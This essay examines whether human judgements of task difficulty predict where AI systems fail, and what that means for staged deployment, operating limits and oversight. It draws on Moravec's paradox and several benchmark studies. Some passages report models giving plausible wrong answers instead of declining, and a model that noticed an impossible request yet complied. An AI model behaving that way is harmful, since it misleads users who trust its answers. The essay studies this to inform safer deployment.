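# How human judgements of task difficulty affect decisions about deploying AI

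## The claim and the terms it rests on

Before an organisation uses an AI system for some work, somebody has to guess which parts the system will get right. Most people can guess from their own sense of difficulty: if a machine can do something hard, it can presumably do something easier. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, warn that a language model that solves one task and then fails a very similar one is likely to confuse people about where such models are worth deploying. A stronger claim is that judgements of difficulty systematically mislead the people who decide where to use AI.

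In early August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was to determine how large a network can grow, when every pair of points has a link in one of *k* colours, before it must contain a triangle of a single colour. The answer grows faster than exponentially in *k*. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime. Two months later the AI company Elorian published a photograph of a long library shelf and asked whether two more books would fit on it. They would fit in the existing gaps, but according to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered, three times out of three, that there was too little space.

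There is no evidence that the model that produced the proofs would also have misjudged the shelf, so the two examples illustrate the idea but prove little about any single system. A system has a jagged capability profile when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike a person's, so that it fails at some tasks people find easy and succeeds at some they find hard.

### Difficulty, stakes and proof

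The word "difficulty" covers several quantities, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Human difficulty is a measure of how often people fail a task or how long they need for it. It depends on which people are measured. A chest X-ray that a radiologist reads in a minute is nearly impossible for almost anyone else to read. *On the Perception of Difficulty*, by Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, points out that a group's average can also be a poor estimate for any one member.

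Perceived difficulty is how hard people expect a task to be, which can differ from how well they perform on it. For example, Kelly and colleagues built a test called Humanity's First Exam, keeping only questions that reviewers judged solvable by common sense or perception, without expertise. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of the prompts right. If the two figures are comparable, the exam was harder for the people than for the machine, even though the questions look easy.

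Machine difficulty is how often a given AI system fails a task under stated conditions. The choice of system matters because the failure rate can change within months. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clock faces, people score 89.1%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best model scored 13.3% when the test came out in September 2025 and 66.7% a year later, so "AI cannot tell the time" was a fair description of the 2025 systems but is a poor one of their successors. Between those dates, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the top model at 50.1% and cited the contrast with a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of "jagged intelligence".

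The test conditions matter as much. Astra's 97.8% is for a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped their prompts into families of four close variants, and counted a family as passed only if the model got all sixteen answers right, four for each variant. Astra passed 92.4% of families. If its errors had fallen at random across the prompts, it would have passed only about 70% (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). Its mistakes therefore cluster on particular questions, which makes it reasonable to call a task hard for a machine rather than say that the machine makes occasional mistakes.

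(Spitzer and colleagues speak also of an AI system's own "perceived difficulty", for which they take its confidence as a stand-in. It is safer to keep confidence separate, since a system can be confident and wrong.)

Stakes are a separate concept and refer to how bad a failure is. Spitzer and colleagues mention two situations in which somebody might misjudge difficulty. In one, a language-learning program gives a beginner words that are much too hard. In the other, a car drives itself on a foggy night. The misjudgement is of the same kind in both, but the stakes are higher with the car, because a failure may kill its user rather than just lose the program a user.

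Difficulty of proof is how much testing it takes to show that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. It gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials without a failure to bring that probability below 0.05, which is about 3/*p* trials. A rate of one in a hundred requires some 300 trials, and one in a million requires some three million. These figures optimistically assume that the trials resemble real use. The formula has no term for how hard the task is. Keeping a car in its lane on an empty motorway is easy for people, but a lapse can be fatal, so the tolerable failure rate is tiny and showing that a system meets it takes a great deal of testing.

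### Moravec's paradox

People suspected that machines struggle with what humans find easy long before language models existed. The best-known statement of the idea is in the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

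*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), a later essay, describes how the surprise came about. By 1965, programs were proving theorems and solving calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. The disparity remained when Moravec wrote the essay. His university had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could offer only a complicated and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

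Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. For hundreds of millions of years, people and their ancestors have needed to see and move to survive, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are "in an absolute sense" not very good at it. They had undervalued seeing and moving because everybody can do both, and had overrated their reasoning because they had no competition until computers arrived.

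Others made similar points. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In 1994, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, said early AI researchers had defined intelligence as whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and symbolic integration, and had left out everything a four-year-old does without effort.

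The evolutionary explanation of Moravec's paradox is incomplete. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that for natural selection to refine a skill, it must not only be old but also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. He suggests that the paradox surprises people because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo ordinary ones. Almost everyone controls their muscles about equally well, but a few people play chess far better than the rest, so chess looks hard and muscle control looks easy. Erdil offers this as speculation and has not tested it. He does not conclude that human and machine difficulty are unrelated, but he thinks the correlation is weak at best. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is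 more sceptical of the paradox itself, which he thinks describes what AI researchers chose to work on.

Even if Moravec was right, not much follows about deployment. He wrote about how hard it is to build a machine with a given skill, but someone deploying a finished system needs to know how often it fails. He also compared whole faculties, such as chess and walking, whereas a hospital compares one scan with another. Faculties that are harder for humans could be easier for machines, while the cases that are harder for humans within each faculty could still mostly be harder for machines too.

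### Three decisions

The difference might do damage in three kinds of decision. Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps, each wider or less supervised than the last. A taxi company might run its automated cars in one quiet suburb with a person at the wheel, then take the person out, then move downtown. An operational envelope is the set of stated conditions under which people may use a system; engineers of automated vehicles call it the operational design domain. For example, a delivery robot might be allowed to cross streets only in daylight and dry weather. Oversight allocation is the choice of which outputs or decisions a person checks when nobody can check them all. If an insurer's AI system drafts ten thousand letters a week and its staff can read only five hundred, the insurer has to choose which ones they read.

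A sense of difficulty could affect each of these decisions. The taxi company starts where driving is easy, the robot's owner draws the boundary around easy conditions, and the insurer's staff read only the letters about complicated claims. If the system has a weakness on some task that looks trivial, that task will come up in the earliest stage, fall well inside the boundary, and produce output that nobody reads.

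### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the claim needs the following premises.

1. Human and machine difficulty rank tasks differently.
2. People predict how an AI system will perform from how hard the task is for people.
3. Decisions about deployment rest on such predictions.
4. Testing and experience do not correct the error in time.

The argument depends on all of these claims, and each could be false while the others are true. If the rankings agreed, for example, predicting from human difficulty would be sound and there would be no error to correct.

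The premise about rankings is too easily satisfied, because any two rankings of a few hundred tasks will differ somewhere. Deployers care whether there is a safe operating region, meaning a range of tasks in which the system almost never errs or in which people reliably catch its errors. If a system gets every human-easy task right but fails on quite different hard tasks than people do, the rankings differ a good deal, yet a company that starts with the easy tasks comes to no harm. Conversely, difficulty concordance, the degree to which a system's errors fall on the items people find hard, may be high overall even though the system fails seriously on a few tasks that everyone finds trivial. Finding a region of low human difficulty in which the system is dependable would therefore refute the premise in the form that matters, but a high correlation alone would not.

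The premise about prediction, a habit called human projection, would be false if people's forecasts of an AI system's success did not follow human difficulty, or stopped following it after people had used the system for a while. However, people don't know the actual human failure rates, so they rely on perceived difficulty. Someone astonished that a model miscounts coffee mugs may be wrong about the model, but may also be wrong about how reliably people count them.

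Individuals' opinions cannot settle whether actual decisions rest on such predictions, because that is a question about how organisations decide. The premise would be false if companies and hospitals set their stages, limits and checks by the system's measured failure rates, or by stakes, law and cost. Showing that they begin with easy tasks does little to settle the question. A self-driving car company with no beliefs about difficulty could still have good reason to begin in a quiet suburb, where cars drive slowly and a crash does less harm. Separating difficulty from stakes and from proof is useful here, since a decision that seems to project human difficulty onto the system may have been made for other reasons.

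The last premise would be refuted if tests before release, or minor incidents soon after it, regularly exposed failures on easy-looking tasks before those failures did serious harm and before the next stage began. Tests may miss these failures because testers who expect no trouble from easy tasks will try few of them, and fifty trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 5%. However, the error may go away without anyone correcting it because the next system is better, as partly happened with clocks, though a new system may also bring weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet.

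The last term to define is "systematically". Human difficulty sometimes misleads, as the bookshelf example shows. Humanity's First Exam adds many more cases, but Kelly and colleagues admitted a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong within four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. A collection selected for surprises cannot show how common surprises are in ordinary work. To be systematic, the error must lean consistently towards too much trust on tasks that look easy, and it must recur across systems and decision-makers, so that the mistakes do not cancel out.

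Showing that human judgements of difficulty are misleading also requires comparing them with some other way of deciding. Suppose people find 900 of 1,000 cases easy, and a system fails on 1% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones. It will make about nine errors on the easy cases and ten on the hard ones. A reviewer with time for 100 checks and no other information can do no better than to check the hard cases. This misses nearly half of the errors, but 100 checks among the easy cases would find only about one. Human difficulty is an incomplete guide here, but it isn't misleading. It would be misleading if the reviewer could have caught more errors by ignoring it or by using another signal that was already available.

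## Do people and machines find the same tasks hard?

How far human difficulty can guide a deployer depends on how closely the human and machine rankings agree. Researchers usually measure the agreement with a rank correlation. They put the tasks in order of how hard people find them, put them in order again by how often the machine fails, and compare each task's two positions. For *n* tasks with no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

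ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a task's two positions. It equals 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the other reversed, and it lies near 0 if they are unrelated. The more familiar Pearson correlation covers the same range but uses the measured values instead of the positions.

The result always depends on the set of tasks, and a different set can change its sign. Suppose people and a machine attempt three mazes and three arithmetic problems, with the following invented failure rates.

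| Task | People who fail | Position for people | Machine failures | Position for machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze A | 10% | 1 | 11% | 4 |
| Maze B | 20% | 2 | 12% | 5 |
| Maze C | 30% | 3 | 13% | 6 |
| Arithmetic A | 50% | 4 | 1% | 1 |
| Arithmetic B | 60% | 5 | 2% | 2 |
| Arithmetic C | 70% | 6 | 3% | 3 |

The two orders agree perfectly within the mazes and within the arithmetic problems, so ρ = 1 for each group. Over all six tasks, each task's two ranks differ by three. The sum of *d*² is therefore 6 × 9 = 54, and ρ = 1 − 324/210 ≈ −0.54. The sign flips because the mazes are easier than the arithmetic problems for people but harder for the machine, and the pooled figure mostly reflects that difference between the groups. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

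Both correlations are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A manager who already uses the machine for mazes and can check only one in three should check maze C, the one people find hardest. A manager deciding whether to give the machine mazes or arithmetic would be wrong to choose mazes on the grounds that people fail them less often, because the machine fails 12% of the mazes on average and only 2% of the arithmetic problems.

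### Within and between kinds of task

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) found a reversal of this sort in real data when they compared people with three frontier models in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. Their main set had 100 puzzles, 20 in each of five families. Solvers had to make 24 from four numbers, find the shortest path through a maze, place rooks so that none attacked another, pick a Minesweeper cell that must be safe (or must hold a mine), or place a digit in a small Sudoku. Of the study's 521 participants, 104 attempted all the main puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each puzzle a hundred times under the main test conditions.

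Within the five puzzle families, the correlation between human and model difficulty averaged 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. Correlations between the models were no higher. When all 100 puzzles were pooled, the correlation between human and model difficulty fell to between −0.51 and −0.32, while correlations between the models were 0.76 to 0.88. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people but the easiest for every model, and mazes were the hardest for the models but easier than average for people. Because all three companies' models share this pattern, a buyer could not avoid it by changing supplier.

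However, these figures measure effort rather than failure. Wang and colleagues measured human difficulty by the time people took to reach a correct answer, and model difficulty by the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model generates while working on a problem) used to reach a valid one. They chose puzzles that both people and models could solve reliably. People got 90.5% of them right, and the models gave valid answers at least 98% of the time. Claude therefore almost always solves even the mazes that count as "hard" for it, but uses more tokens to do so. A company that needed mazes solved could safely have used any of the three models, whatever the pooled correlation.

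Board size may also explain the agreement within families. The mazes ranged from 6×6 to 8×8 cells and the rook boards from 4×4 to 6×6, and larger boards probably take both people and models longer. The agreement was also uneven. Correlations with people were between 0.77 and 0.86 for the rooks puzzles, but only 0.15 for Gemini on arithmetic and 0.17 for GPT on Sudoku. With 20 puzzles in a family, neither of these two low correlations is distinguishable from zero.

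Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *LEVANTE-bench*, which compared vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, with 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tests covered mathematics, completing visual patterns, reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings, rotating shapes in the mind, understanding sentences, and vocabulary. This study did measure difficulty by errors. The tests adapted to each child, which made raw scores not comparable, so the researchers estimated difficulty with a statistical model. In its basic form, a child of ability θ gets an item of difficulty δ right with probability *e*^(θ−δ) / (1 + *e*^(θ−δ)), so a child whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance.

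Children's and models' accuracies were positively correlated across the six tests, more strongly for the better models. Within a test, the correlations were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better on addition and the models on fractions. The hardest mathematics items for the models involved counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate, whereas the models did better with three-dimensional ones.

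Some of those weak correlations are little evidence of whether people and models find the same items hard. All the models were close to chance at mental rotation, and a system that guesses fails equally often on every item, so its errors cannot follow anyone's ranking of difficulty. In mathematics, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every item in the analysis right, which left no errors to correlate.

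The results across kinds of task come from five families of tasks in one study and six in the other, and neither set was a random sample of the work people do. Replacing one or two families might change the sign of either result. It can also be unclear what counts as one kind of task. A parent or an employer would probably treat addition and fractions as one kind, school mathematics, with fractions the harder part, but the models' results on them looked more like results from separate families. Using human difficulty as a guide within one kind of task therefore assumes that the tasks are also of one kind for the machine.

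### Counting failures

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares people and models on a large number of words, some of which each group missed. The words came from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, which gives players seven letters and asks for every word of four letters or more that they can make from them, always including one particular letter. Data from 10,000 players per puzzle showed what share of them found each word. The researchers gave 58 consecutive daily puzzles, with 2,710 answers in all, to 39 configurations of models from the Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini families. Because the puzzles were consecutive, nobody had picked the words to be surprising.

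The rank correlation between players' and models' misses ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 and was highest for Claude and GPT. Even at 0.42, the human order accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the model's order (0.42² ≈ 0.18). Ninety-one per cent of players found "data", but 94% of the models' attempts missed it. The mismatch was almost as large for "papa" and "toon".

The weakest systems did not produce the whole effect, although 30 of the 39 configurations were Qwen models and even the best of those found fewer than a quarter of the answers. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 configurations made 195 attempts at it, and about 12 succeeded. Even if Claude and GPT had made all 12 of the successful attempts, they would still have missed the word in 33 of their 45 attempts. Tuck and Verma suspect that the models avoid letter patterns that look improbable, such as the alternating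 letters of "papa", but they have not tested this.

Two features of the game weaken the comparison between people and models. Players could use hints, which makes the words look easier for people than they are. A model that left a word off its open-ended list may have stopped early, which is different from getting a question wrong. None of the models used a forbidden letter in a final answer, so they had trouble finding words rather than following the rules.

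The Spelling Bee is a narrow test. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested AI agents, meaning models that operate a computer by themselves, on 108 realistic desktop tasks. In one task, the agent files an expenses claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, while new emails arrive that change what it should do. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. A task counted as easy for humans if annotators expected a skilled person to finish it in less than half an hour, and as hard if they expected it to take more than two hours. A task counted as easy for agents if five models earned, on average, more than 70% of the available credit, and as hard if they earned less than 30%.

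By this measure, 76.3% of the human-hard tasks were hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of the medium tasks and 44.4% of the human-easy ones. But only 11.1% of the human-easy tasks were easy for agents. An organisation that started by giving agents the shortest tasks would have seen fewer failures than one that started with the longest, but still a great many. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20 to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

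The rankings broadly agreed, but there was still no safe operating region, even among the tasks people found easiest. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues had also looked for such a region in language tasks and found none. The human-easy tasks that the agents failed often involved timing or visual perception. In one, a promotional pop-up drifts across a booking page. A person follows it and closes it without thinking. An agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is, and clicks there after the button has moved.

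The same data give a reason to be cautious about measuring machine difficulty by effort, which is how the puzzle study measured it. The agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer. They used between 301 and 450 steps on 18.9% of the human-easy tasks and 42.9% of the human-hard ones. Their success was less closely related to human time. The evaluation group METR had earlier found that agents' success on software tasks depends mainly on how long the tasks take people. *OSWORLD 2.0* presents its results as evidence that this holds only partly for other computer work, and explains that difficulty for an agent depends on what a task demands as well as on its length. Other researchers have turned this idea into rating scales.

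These percentages have several limitations. Half the tasks take a person more than 1.6 hours, so the human-easy group must be small, and replacing a few of its tasks could change its percentages considerably. The designers also chose to include features of real work that earlier tests had neglected, and the agents turned out to handle several of these poorly. They measured human difficulty by annotators' estimates of how long the tasks take, which partly reflect perceived difficulty. The agents date from June 2026 or earlier, and their successors are stronger.

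### Narayanan's objection

All these studies correlate human and machine difficulty only across tasks that somebody thought worth testing. This selection is central to Arvind Narayanan's criticism of Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he complains that researchers repeat the paradox as fact although nobody has tested it. A proper test would sample tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other, but it is hard to decide which tasks to sample.

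He divides the plot of human difficulty against machine difficulty into four quarters. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Programmers automate such tasks every day, and nobody writes about it. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. AI researchers are interested in the other two quarters. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, like football, are good tests of progress, while tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines, like searching the web, make good products. Anyone who looks only at those two quarters will see a strong negative relationship between human and machine difficulty, whatever the full plot looks like.

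The correlation between human and machine difficulty has no value until someone specifies which tasks count and how often each comes up. Suppose tasks are sorted into four groups by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. With 100 tasks in each group, the correlation is zero. If the two groups where people and machines agree are removed, it becomes −1. If those two groups instead have 900 tasks each and the others keep 100 each, it is +0.8. For a deployer, the natural choice is the work that the system will actually receive.

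Among tasks of a similar kind, those that are harder for people also tend to be harder for machines, as the puzzles, the Spelling Bee and the desktop tasks all show. This contradicts the claim that whatever is hard for people is usually easy for machines, and the evidence for that claim came from a biased selection. The conflict between the puzzle study and the children's tests suggests that human difficulty is an unreliable guide when comparing different kinds of task, though the evidence covers only eleven families of task.

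A third reading is that a given system fails often on some tasks that people find easy. Narayanan's argument doesn't affect this reading, because examples are enough to support it, however many other tasks are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. This reading also matters most for finding a safe operating region.

Narayanan also disputes the other half of the paradox, that reasoning comes easily to machines. Moravec had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules. Narayanan replies that these do well in closed domains with complete rules, such as chess, but fail in the real world, where reasoning needs common sense. In January 2026 he wrote that reasoning that could replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

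In mathematics, his view is now out of date. OpenAI's solutions to ten major open problems came seven months later, and Wang and colleagues cite another OpenAI preprint from September on how solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. They judge the latest systems comparable to highly skilled human researchers. This is original research on questions that professionals had been unable to answer, so it is no longer tenable to say that reasoning at that level is beyond AI.

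His explanation has held up better than his prediction. He suggests that AI reasoning may be held back by a lack of verifiers, meaning quick and accurate ways to check whether an answer is good. A system can play millions of games of chess and learn who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments. Proofs are more like chess, since a computer can check a fully formal one line by line. If he is right about verifiers, mathematics should be one of the first sciences where AI succeeds, and success there is weak evidence about how it will do in law. Part of his complaint was that such different tasks don't fit well under the single heading of "reasoning".

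Narayanan also does not think that the hard cases will stay hard. Computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning brought a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012. The main ideas behind that jump dated largely from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. People who took comfort from the difficulty of vision had no warning, and Narayanan thinks that those who now take comfort from the difficulty of robotics could be surprised in the same way.

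### ARC-AGI-3

In 2026, a large gap between people and AI systems on one set of games lasted about five months. On 25 March, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games and a controlled study of 458 people. People solved every game. According to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026), every frontier system initially scored below 1%, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

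ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that scores then rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July to 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on 17 November.

The gap in March was real, but the contrast between 100% and less than 1% exaggerated it, because people could solve every game without finding every game easy. A forum user, momom2, pointed out in *momom2's shortform* that a game qualified if at least two people in ten solved it, and called the comparison "basically p-hacking". A game that eight people in ten failed could therefore qualify, although it would be hard by any ordinary measure of human difficulty. The foundation had used a similar rule for its previous test, ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each task in that test, and at least two solved it.

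The machines' score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by a typical person who completed it. A system gets no bonus for being quicker than the person, and later levels count for more, according to the technology site The Decoder. A system could finish some levels using many more actions than a person and get little credit for them, so a score of 0.5% is not a failure rate of 99.5%. These objections affect the size of the original gap, but they do not account for a rise from 0.5% to 100% on the same scale.

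Part of the rise came from changing the test conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so it had to start again at every move. OpenAI reran the games with one setting that kept the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. Together, the two settings tripled the score, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. ARC Prize defended its setup as the fair way to compare companies' models.

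ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. The 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra also comes from the adapted setup. The same model, playing the same games in the same month, can therefore look well short of people or equal to them, depending on what the software around it lets it remember. Someone who reads a published score before deploying a model needs to know which setup their own software more closely resembles.

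Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff expected that even a system able to solve the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The staff had designed the test and watched hundreds of people attempt it, but they misjudged what would stay hard for machines over six months.

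The rapid change on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over to ordinary work. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize itself warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. In Narayanan's terms, they are closed domains. The drifting pop-up is a different problem, because nothing in a turn-based game moves while the player is thinking.

The change does not apply to every current model either. In the ARC Prize results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% in November, but the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November. A company that reads about the best models and then deploys a smaller one to save money may get a system that still has the mismatch seen in March.

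## Language tasks: errors on questions people find easy

A chatbot that gets most sums right is riskier than one that gets them all wrong, because people soon stop giving sums to a chatbot that always fails. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) describes models that could add numbers of fifty digits or more but failed when asked to add 3913 and 92. The same request written as "3913 + 92 =" might get the right answer. Someone who had seen the models get the long additions right would see no reason to check the short one.

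Their study is the main evidence that language models had no safe operating region, even among questions people find easy. It covers models released between 2020 and 2023, so only tests of newer models can show how much of the finding still holds.

### Models from 2020 to 2023

Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models on five kinds of task. Ten were GPT models from OpenAI, ten were LLaMA models from Meta and twelve were BLOOM models from the BigScience research collaboration. Some were "raw", meaning trained only to continue text. The rest had also been trained to follow instructions, in some cases using people's ratings of their answers.

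| Task | Items | What the model had to do | Feature used to gauge difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | How many times a digit is carried |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble 3 to 20 letters into a word | Number of letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the most populous city within some distance of another | How obscure the city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings |
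| Transformations | 730 | Rework a text, for example by listing a patient's drugs alphabetically | Length, and how much the text must change |

To put the five tasks on one scale of perceived difficulty, the researchers asked participants how likely people were to fail various items. They then fitted a curve that turned each feature into a score from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to fail. Adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" scores 50. Many of the science questions score close to 100 because most participants were not experts.

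Each model received every item in 15 wordings. The researchers sorted the answers, about 4.2 million, into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer might be a refusal, an excuse, or text that does not answer the question.

Accuracy fell as perceived difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM on addition. A person who expected more mistakes on harder questions would have been right, but the models also made mistakes on the easiest ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy items. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

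These two results are compatible. Suppose a model gets 80% of the easiest questions right, then 65%, 50%, 35% and 20% as perceived difficulty rises. Its accuracy falls at each step, but it still fails one in five of the easiest questions. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a measure of difficulty concordance other than correlation, on which a model scores perfectly if it gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. The models with further training were more accurate than the raw ones but scored lower on this measure.

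A model can also be safe if it declines the questions it would get wrong. The raw models often gave no usable answer, but the user could at least see that they had failed. Further training replaced most of these non-answers with either correct answers or plausible wrong ones. In an invented example, a raw model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and leaves 50 unanswered. After further training, it gets 40 right and 55 wrong, and leaves 5 unanswered. It is right twice as often, but the share of its failures that look like real answers has risen from 30 in 80 to 55 in 60. The models also did not reliably decline more often as questions got harder. There was no level of difficulty above which a model always declined, and almost no range of easy questions on which it never erred.

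A second study tested whether people would catch such errors. Participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said that they were unsure. The dangerous mistake was to mark a wrong answer as correct, and participants made it rarely enough for safety only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Both are easy to check. For example, anybody can see whether "quoting" uses the right seven letters. On other tasks, participants accepted wrong answers too often, even on questions they considered easy. They could recognise hard questions as hard, but they did not reject answers to hard questions more often, even though more of those answers were wrong.

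The participants were paid volunteers recruited online, and specialists checking work in their own field might do better. Still, the result is evidence against the common claim that errors on easy questions are harmless because anyone would notice them.

### Tests since 2024

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools such as calculators, and "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tried two early reasoning models from OpenAI and two ordinary models. One of the reasoning models, o1-preview, unscrambled nineteen letters into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate the mismatch, so the examples show that it persisted in 2024 but not how common it was.

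Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, measured a similar failure using several versions of a puzzle. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. Changing the numbers makes the puzzle no harder for a person, but GPT-4 got one version right almost every time and another almost never. Over four versions, GPT-4 averaged 48% correct, GPT-4o 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most other models stayed below 40%.

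Reasoning models did better. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, but its accuracy still varied widely when only the numbers changed. The scores of o1-preview and o3-mini varied little, and both averaged above 70% on three related puzzles.

Some of the improvement on such puzzles may come from models having seen them in training, so a correct answer to a well-known puzzle is weak evidence that the underlying failure is gone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the original puzzle, solved it almost perfectly but did badly on a close variant that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy on that puzzle rose from near zero to near perfect, but it still failed the variant.

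Another such question became famous in early 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a user of the social network Mastodon, who wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, even though he needed to take the car with him.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 questions that Tang calls trivially easy for people, such as whether someone whose internet connection is down should search online for help or phone the provider. GPT-4o got 39.7% right and its successor GPT-5.4 got 70.7%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason, got 80.3%. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every attempt. Tang had no formal human baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the models share blind spots or those questions are bad.

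Extra reasoning raised scores by only about three points in Tang's test, and in some categories it lowered them by 20 points or more. Each category has five questions, so a 20-point drop may come from a single question. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported something similar for puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). On the simplest versions, ordinary models matched or beat their reasoning counterparts, which often found the solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

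*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores for recent models. It tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests included distances, prices and quantities that invite calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, handled 54.8% of the requests correctly. It complied without objection in 31.1% of cases, and in 13.5% it noticed the problem but complied anyway.

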